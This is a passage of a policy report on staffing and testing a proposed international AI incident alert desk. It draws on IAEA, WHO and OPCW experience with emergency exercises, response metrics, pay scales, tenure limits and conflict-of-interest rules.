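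Reading a random sample of the alerts that software ranks lowest is useful but gives limited reassurance. If an officer reads 100 of them and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%. But if only five alerts in 1,000 are real emergencies, a sample of 100 will often contain none, so the officer has mostly confirmed that the software ranks junk low. The desk can learn more by planting realistic alerts and seeing what happens to them.

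### Training people and testing telephones

In 2021 the IAEA ran 71 classes, totalling 142 hours, for 191 staff responders, according to its *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*. The agency's emergency centre also holds four internal full response exercises every year, according to an IAEA brochure.

An AI desk could certify people before their first week on call by having them handle a simulated alert from start to finish, and repeat the test every year. A yearly refresher would be enough for procedures, but knowledge of what models can do goes out of date much faster, so the desk should update it every month or two.

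The IAEA also tests the whole international system through convention exercises, which are named after the treaties on notification and assistance and have three levels. The simplest tests whether national contact points answer at any hour and how fast, the next rehearses one part of the system, such as requesting assistance, and the last simulates a severe emergency from start to finish. According to the IAEA, 13 exercises took place in roughly the year to mid-2025, and four of them practised assessing an accident and forecasting its course. The full simulation takes place only every three to five years. The IAEA (2025) reported that in June 2025 more than 75 countries spent 36 hours responding to an imaginary disaster at a Romanian power plant.

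Getting people to answer even a simple message has proved hard. In 2024 only 42% of contact points confirmed a test message through the IAEA's website and other channels such as email and fax, down from 51% the year before, according to the IAEA. Some of the others may have read the message, but the sender can't know that. Nuclear authorities have had decades to practise, so a new AI network will probably do worse at first.

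The rules of a test also affect how reassuring the result is. In the WHO's twice-yearly tests in the Americas, a contact point failed the telephone test only if nobody answered any of its numbers on at least two different dates. The WHO describes these rules in a report on 2016, when governments in the region answered just 10 of 30 real verification requests within 24 hours. Answering on the second day may be good enough for a slow outbreak, but an AI desk should count it as a failure.

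Email results can also be misleading. The WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025) reports that 31 countries and areas took part in the late 2025 round of a yearly exercise in the Western Pacific. In the rounds from 2008 to 2024, the organisers reached an average of 99% of participants by email but only 64% by telephone. When they replaced the usual outbreak scenario with a radiological event in 2023, the share of participants who supplied information for other countries fell to 42%, from 100% the year before. AI incidents will be at least as unfamiliar to most of the officials who receive the alerts.

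A daytime exercise suits people who are learning the procedure, but it can't show who answers at night. A South-East Asian exercise in 2025, for example, ran from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Indian time (WHO, 2025). The IAEA went ahead with a three-day exercise under harder conditions in March 2020, when its own staff and many national responders were working from home because of COVID-19 (IAEA, *EPR Insights*, 2020).

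The same newsletter describes an exercise with Ireland that simulated a traffic accident involving a van carrying radioactive material near a Dublin concert arena. Officials had to sort through hundreds of invented social media posts, including rumours and news clips, on a platform closed to the public. An AI desk could run a similar exercise with forged transcripts and contradictory witnesses. It should use a separate exercise website, as the IAEA does, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

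### Measuring whether the desk works

Four measures would cover most of what governments need to know. The targets here are suggestions.

| Measure | Target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to authenticate | 30 minutes for listed contacts, two hours for others | Looks better if staff neglect strangers |
| Time to first judgement | Two hours, day or night | Staff can choose "keep watching" to stop the clock |
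| Planted alerts missed | Under 5% | Staff can catch them all by escalating everything |
| False escalations | No fixed number; an outsider reviews each one | Falls if staff become too cautious |

For the two times, the secretariat should publish the slowest tenth as well as the median, and report nights and weekends separately. A desk that answers in ten minutes on weekdays but takes eleven hours on Sundays can still have a low median.

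Showing that a desk is reliable takes quite a few planted alerts. If staff catch all 24 planted in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 alerts without a miss. At two hours each, these would use less than 2% of the year's triage time. An umpire should stop each test once the officer has decided what to do, because full checks would take another 1,200 hours and might involve a minister. Some planted alerts should be hoaxes, so that staff can't do well by escalating everything.

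False escalations are harder to judge fairly, because waking people can be the right decision even if the alert is probably false. Reviewers should therefore see only what the officer knew at the time. Officers should also write down a probability for every alert. After a year or two, roughly a fifth of the alerts they rated at 20% should have proved genuine. If the share is much lower or higher, the desk will know whether to lower or raise its estimates.

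A desk can have a budget, a logo and a 24-hour telephone number and still exist mostly on paper. The signs are fairly easy to spot:

- nobody has called the contact list outside office hours
- the roster names experts whose employers never agreed to release them, or who are on several other rosters
- the duty officer needs a director's signature to telephone a government
- access agreements with developers have been "under negotiation" for a year
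- the log contains no rejected alerts with reasons, and no corrected mistakes
- every exercise has been a success

An unannounced call at 3 a.m. on a public holiday would expose several of these problems within an hour and cost almost nothing. Member states should be able to order one without telling the desk's managers.

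## Recruiting and keeping AI experts in an international body

An alert desk with an expert available to answer a call at 3 a.m. can still lose that expert a few months later. AI experts can earn more elsewhere, and several international organisations limit how long their staff can stay. Both problems are real, but published pay scales and staffing figures suggest they are more limited than they first appear.

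### What the jobs pay

A specialist with a few years' experience would probably join a UN body at grade P-3 or P-4, and a team leader at P-5. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which regulates pay across the UN system, lists the net base salary for each grade in its *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* (2026). The employer then adds a percentage for local living costs. In January 2026 this was 53.1% in Vienna and 86.8% in Geneva, according to the ICSC's *Consolidated Post Adjustment Circular* (2026).

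UN staff generally pay no national income tax on these salaries, but they do contribute to a pension. Pagan's *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations* (2026) shows a contribution of about $1,400 a month for someone in the middle of the P-4 scale.

| Employer | Yearly pay | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| UN, P-3 starting pay | $109,000 in Vienna, $133,000 in Geneva | Already net |
| UN, P-4 starting pay | $132,000 in Vienna, $161,000 in Geneva | Already net |
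| UN, P-5 starting pay | $158,000 in Vienna, $193,000 in Geneva | Already net |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000–145,000 ($87,000–195,000) | Roughly $65,000–119,000 after tax |
| EU AI Office, technology specialists' grade | €53,000–77,000 ($62,000–90,000) | Before EU tax and allowances |
| Leading US developers | Often several hundred thousand dollars, plus shares | Before tax |

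The British range comes from *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advert that closed in September 2026. A UN P-3 posted to London would start on about $126,000 net, slightly more than someone on the institute's top salary keeps after tax, although the institute's pay looks better before tax. An international desk could therefore compete with the best-known national institute on pay.

The EU figures are for contract staff in function group IV, the grade at which the AI Office hires technology specialists. They come from a Joint Research Centre (2026) advert for a financial job in Brussels. The basic salary can be higher for people with long experience. *Expert on Artificial Intelligence*, an advert from the EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament, lists up to €8,009 a month.

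AI developers have no common published pay scale, so any comparison with them is rough. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 and keeps 60% of it, or $240,000. That is about a quarter more than a new P-5 takes home in Geneva, and some people would accept the lower pay for work they believe in. Company shares are the bigger obstacle, because they can be worth more than the salary and a public body has nothing similar to offer.

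UN pay is unlikely to catch up soon. In July 2026 the ICSC decided to freeze net pay in New York during a two-year study, according to *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. FICSA says the freeze affects purchasing power everywhere because New York is the base for the whole system. The ICSC has also proposed a new package of allowances, which would start in July 2027 if the General Assembly agrees.

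### Other reasons good candidates turn the job down

International organisations attract many applicants. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy in the two years to June 2025. An AI desk would have to find the few applicants who can read an AI agent's logs before a developer hires them. The UN Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) calls recruitment across 28 organisations "still conventional".

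Slow hiring leaves posts vacant. If four people leave a triage desk each year and each replacement arrives nine months later, three posts are vacant on average. In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts (15%) were vacant, partly because a tight budget had delayed recruitment. The desk could at least start recruiting early, since it knows when contracts end. The IAEA already sends governments a forecast of the next two years' vacancies.

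Nationality also narrows the choice of candidates. The IAEA must put competence first but also recruit from as many countries as possible, and 108 of its 180 member states have someone in a regular professional post. The Far East has 52 fewer staff than its budget contributions would imply, and North America has 31 fewer. The same measure might help an AI desk recruit specialists, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers and also pay large shares of UN budgets. Specialists from countries with no AI laboratories or testing institutes would be harder to find.

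An earlier AI Office call, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, had stricter rules, requiring EU citizenship, two EU languages and a pass in an entry test. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors visas, according to its *Careers* page. But British security vetting usually requires at least two years of recent residence, so a desk couldn't count on one country's vetting system to clear a multinational staff quickly.

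The desk wouldn't have to keep all its staff in Vienna or Geneva, which are a long way from most AI laboratories. IAEA safeguards inspectors, who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material, can be based in Vienna, Tokyo or Toronto. A few AI specialists in California could take calls in the early evening, when it is 3 a.m. in Vienna, and would find it easier to stay in touch with their field.

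Access to models may matter more to good researchers than the city they work in. The UK institute has early access to models and offers recruits opportunities to publish. An international desk would start without that access, and much of its work would be too confidential to publish. An evaluator who spent three years there reading other people's logs could leave knowing less about current models than when they joined, with little work to show the next employer.

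Short contracts add to the risk for anyone moving a family. AI Office contract staff can generally stay for six years at most, according to the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) notice. IAEA staff qualify for a retirement benefit only after five years, according to the agency's *Conditions of employment for professional staff* page, so the pension is a weak attraction for an expert on a three-year contract. A rental subsidy helps newcomers for up to seven years but covers no more than 40% of the rent.

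Competition for AI experts is also growing. The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract staff in the AI Office during 2027. Some will go to lawyers and paralegals, but the technology specialists will come from the same small pool.

### The seven-year limit

IAEA professional staff usually start with a three-year contract, and the maximum stay is "normally" seven years, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff* page. The policy is meant to bring in fresh knowledge and to let countries benefit when their nationals come home with new skills. A small country may benefit more from an expert who returns knowing how the emergency centre works than from having that person stay in Vienna.

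Under a strict seven-year limit, a centre of 29 would replace about four people a year, or one in seven, and more if some left early. Staff would have served about three and a half years on average, so half of them might never have handled a major emergency together.

Training adds to the loss. New safeguards inspectors spend six months in a structured programme, according to the IAEA vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* (2025). If an AI desk took on four newcomers a year and each needed six months of training, it would lose two working years annually. With three posts vacant as well, about five of the 29 posts would be either empty or held by trainees at any time.

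But the limit applies only "normally", and the IAEA evidently lets many people stay longer. If the limit were strict and final contracts lasted two years, about 325 of the IAEA's 1,136 regular professionals would have been on a final contract in June 2025, but only 83 were. During the two years to June 2025, 249 regular professional staff left, or about one in nine each year. At that rate, a centre of 29 would lose three people a year.

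Departures also affect the staff who help the emergency centre part-time. At these turnover rates, the IAEA would have to train 20 to 30 new responders a year to keep about 200 certified. It seems to be managing this, since it had almost 200 certified responders in 2019 and has more than 200 now.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has applied a firmer limit of seven years on staff tenure, which its member states have repeatedly had to soften. They adopted the limit in 1999 and built on it in a later decision on tenure, OPCW (2003). In 2011 they renewed an exception for verification and inspection work. The OPCW presented the exception as a one-time measure, and it expired in April 2016.

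By November 2023, governments were again worried that the tenure policy might limit the secretariat's ability to do its job. Their decision that month allowed one-year extensions for up to three years beyond the tenure limit, in no more than ten posts at a time (OPCW, 2023). According to the diplomats who led the negotiations, governments had largely agreed on extensions but not on rehiring former staff (OPCW, 2023).

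The member states accepted rehiring sixteen months later. Under the decision in OPCW (2025), former staff can compete for selected posts, normally after three years away, and serve another seven years. Nobody can return twice, and rehired staff can fill at most 20 posts at once. The member states will review the policy in 2027, so it is too early to know how well it works.

An organisation whose experts need years to learn their work should expect to need exceptions to a seven-year tenure rule. The head of IRENA, the international renewable energy agency, proposed changing its tenure rules, partly to make it an "employer of choice" (*Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy*).

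There is a reasonable case that regular staff turnover suits AI experts better than chemical weapons inspectors. An inspector's knowledge of nerve agents stays useful for decades, whereas an evaluator who left an AI laboratory three years ago may never have worked with anything like the current models. Regular departures would make room for people who have worked with them.

The argument is right about evaluators, but it supports terms much shorter than seven years. If knowledge of models goes out of date within months, an expert will be far behind by year five without some other way to stay current. Frequent access to new models, or a few months a year at a national institute, would help more than replacing experts when their terms end.

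Much of a duty officer's knowledge stays useful for a long time. After five years, an officer may know which contact point never answers on Fridays, how a particular company words its denials, and what mistakes the desk made last time. The secretariat loses this knowledge when officers rotate out. The best arrangement is probably short terms for evaluators and long ones for duty officers, with OPCW-style rehiring for evaluators who want to return after a few years elsewhere.

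### Borrowing people, training them or paying them more

Secondment from national institutes looks like the most useful way to staff a new desk. The institute keeps paying the expert, who arrives with recent experience and has a job to go back to. The WHO has borrowed outbreak specialists for more than two decades through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, whose member institutions usually keep paying the people they send. This works because public health institutes employ many such specialists and gain experience from the deployments. AI institutes are few and busy, so a promise to lend someone "when available" may be of little use in a crisis, and a commitment to lend a named person for two years is more useful.

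Governments also pay for individual specialists, whom the IAEA calls cost-free experts. They let an organisation add a rare skill without waiting for a new budget. The IAEA's main staffing figures cover only people on its regular budget, which makes it hard to tell how much it depends on cost-free experts. A triage desk should publish how many it has, since it may be unable to replace them if their governments stop paying.

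Junior officer schemes have a clearer record. Governments paid for 57 junior professional officers at the IAEA in the two years to June 2025, almost the same number as in the previous two years. These schemes provide a steady supply of capable people, but a recent graduate shouldn't decide alone whether to wake a minister. At an AI desk, junior officers could maintain the files on developers, plant test alerts and work beside a senior officer on busy days. The best could later apply for regular posts, having already been trained.

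Traineeships can reach people whom these schemes miss. For decades, the IAEA has trained young graduates from developing countries in safeguards, and some have become inspectors. A similar programme for AI could teach log analysis and incident handling to people from countries with no institute. Even trainees who never join the desk would be useful, because their governments would have someone who understands an alert.

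Fellowships for mid-career engineers are less proven for this kind of work. The IAEA hosted 311 interns in the same two years, but an internship mainly introduces someone to an organisation. A one-year fellowship could attract an engineer between jobs who doesn't want a UN career. A year is barely long enough to learn the work and be ready for night shifts, so fellows would be more useful building tools and exercises.

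Recruiting directly from developers brings in the most current knowledge, and the UK institute's experience shows that higher pay helps. The institute adds a technical allowance to the ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. Its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The allowance is probably only part of why they joined, since few other public employers offer similar access to models.

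It is less clear that the institute can keep them. Its careers page quotes praise from a chief scientist and a research director, but lists both as "former". A job listing on Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* page asks recruits to be able to stay at least 24 months, which suggests the institute plans for fairly short stays.

A UN body would need an exception from the common pay system to offer the same allowance, and its doctors or nuclear engineers might reasonably ask why they don't get it too. A desk outside the UN system could set its own pay. Either way, an allowance tied to a scarce skill is easier to defend than a higher grade, because the employer can reduce it for new recruits if the skill becomes common.

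Part-time rosters, such as the IAEA's 200 responders, have perhaps the best record of these remedies. They suit experts who would never move to Vienna, and people who work on current models all week stay up to date at no cost to the desk. However, an AI desk would have to ask other employers to release people for training, while the IAEA can tell its own staff to attend.

### Rules for divided loyalties

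Staff of an international secretariat are supposed to work for all its members. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations* describe staff responsibilities as "not national but exclusively international". A pledge like this is useful, but a borrowed expert's home employer will still decide on their next promotion.

Experts on loan from a company or government should not handle alerts about that employer or its direct rivals, since a company can gain as much from a rival's disgrace as from its own good reputation. The lender should commit to a fixed term and have no right to recall the expert early, because it could use a recall to quietly punish an unwelcome finding. Someone on the secretariat's own payroll should make the final judgement on every alert.

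Experts on loan from developers need tighter limits. They could teach officers how a company stores its transcripts, or help design exercises, but they shouldn't see another company's records. Regular staff who used to work for a developer should sell their shares in it before they start. If they can't, because the shares don't trade publicly or haven't vested, they should not work on cases about any AI company whose troubles could affect the share price. That might rule out most of the job for someone with a large holding in a leading developer.

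Consultants need similar rules. The IAEA had 280 consultants on its regular budget in June 2025, and it has strengthened the conflict-of-interest provisions in their contracts, including on commercial advantage. Consultants would appeal to a new desk because they can often start quickly. The desk should check their other clients before each case, since an earlier declaration of no conflicts may be out of date.

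Staff will also leave for developers they once assessed, which is harder to regulate. An officer who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently without meaning to. As soon as staff begin talking to a developer about a job, they should tell their manager and stop working on its alerts. For a year after leaving, they shouldn't contact the desk on the new employer's behalf.

The desk could also require a six-month gap on full pay before staff join a company whose conduct they have judged in the past year. If two people a year needed this, it would cost one annual salary. A two-year ban would offer more protection, but it would deter the people the desk most wants to hire, who can't spend that long away from the field. Some movement to developers is useful, because a former duty officer working at one knows what the desk will ask during an overnight emergency and why it needs a prompt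 answer.

Reliance on a few rich countries may be the hardest risk to avoid. Only 16 of the IAEA's 180 member states have arrangements to pay for junior officers, and most of the 16 are wealthy, though they include China and Russia. If the same few governments lent an AI desk most of its experts, other states would have reason to doubt its independence, and a change of government in one country could quickly leave the desk without several of them. The WHO, for example, made cuts soon after the United States announced its withdrawal.

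A desk could let each country pay for at most two people and keep every duty officer on the regular budget. Countries that lend experts could also contribute to a common fund for specialists from countries that can't afford to lend them. Otherwise poorer states would be represented mostly in junior posts. The desk would also have to seek applicants beyond the usual countries, since about 90% of the IAEA's applications from developing countries come from just 44 of them.

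### A desk of thirty

A staff of 30 is twice what 300 alerts a month would require, which leaves room for vacancies, training and two emergencies at once. The staff mix below is a suggestion, and the lengths of stay are assumptions.

| Role | People | Who pays | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and deputy | 2 | Secretariat | 7 years |
| Duty officers | 8 | Secretariat | 7 years |
| Forensic specialists | 6 | Secretariat, with a technical allowance | 5 years |
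| Model evaluators | 6 | Secretariat for three, with the allowance; national institutes for three | 2½ years |
| Lawyer, and an officer for contacts and exercises | 2 | Secretariat | 7 years |
| Systems engineers | 2 | Secretariat | 5 years |
| Junior officers | 4 | Governments and the common fund | 2 years |

Six of the eight duty officers are needed to staff one seat around the clock, and the other two cover vacancies and training. If the junior officers don't take night calls, the desk still needs at least 16 outside specialists to fill seven on-call roles, with each person on call one week in six. These specialists should include biosecurity and hospital experts.

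About eight people would leave each year, twice as many as under a plain seven-year limit. More than half would be evaluators and junior officers, whose departures the desk can plan for. The desk would lose fewer than two people a year from among the managers, duty officers, lawyer and contacts officer, who hold most of its institutional memory.

The secretariat would pay 23 of the 30. If it appointed the two managers and its own three evaluators at P-5, the forensic specialists, lawyer and contacts officer at P-4, and the rest at P-3, their net pay at Vienna starting rates would be about $2.9 million a year. Pension contributions, insurance, relocation and computing would be extra.

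A 50% technical allowance for the nine evaluators and forensic specialists would add about $630,000. An evaluator would then take home about $237,000, close to what the engineer with the $400,000 salary takes home, but would still receive no shares. The cost is modest if the allowance fills posts that would otherwise stay empty.

If the largest lender withdrew, the desk would lose two people. If every outside payer withdrew, it would lose seven but keep all its duty officers and half its evaluators. It could still answer the phone and question a developer, though it would have to ask others for help with model testing much sooner.

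If the first duty officers all start in the same spring on identical contracts, they will reach the seven-year limit together. The secretariat should give some of them shorter first contracts and others an early promise of an extension, so that no more than two are due to leave in any year.
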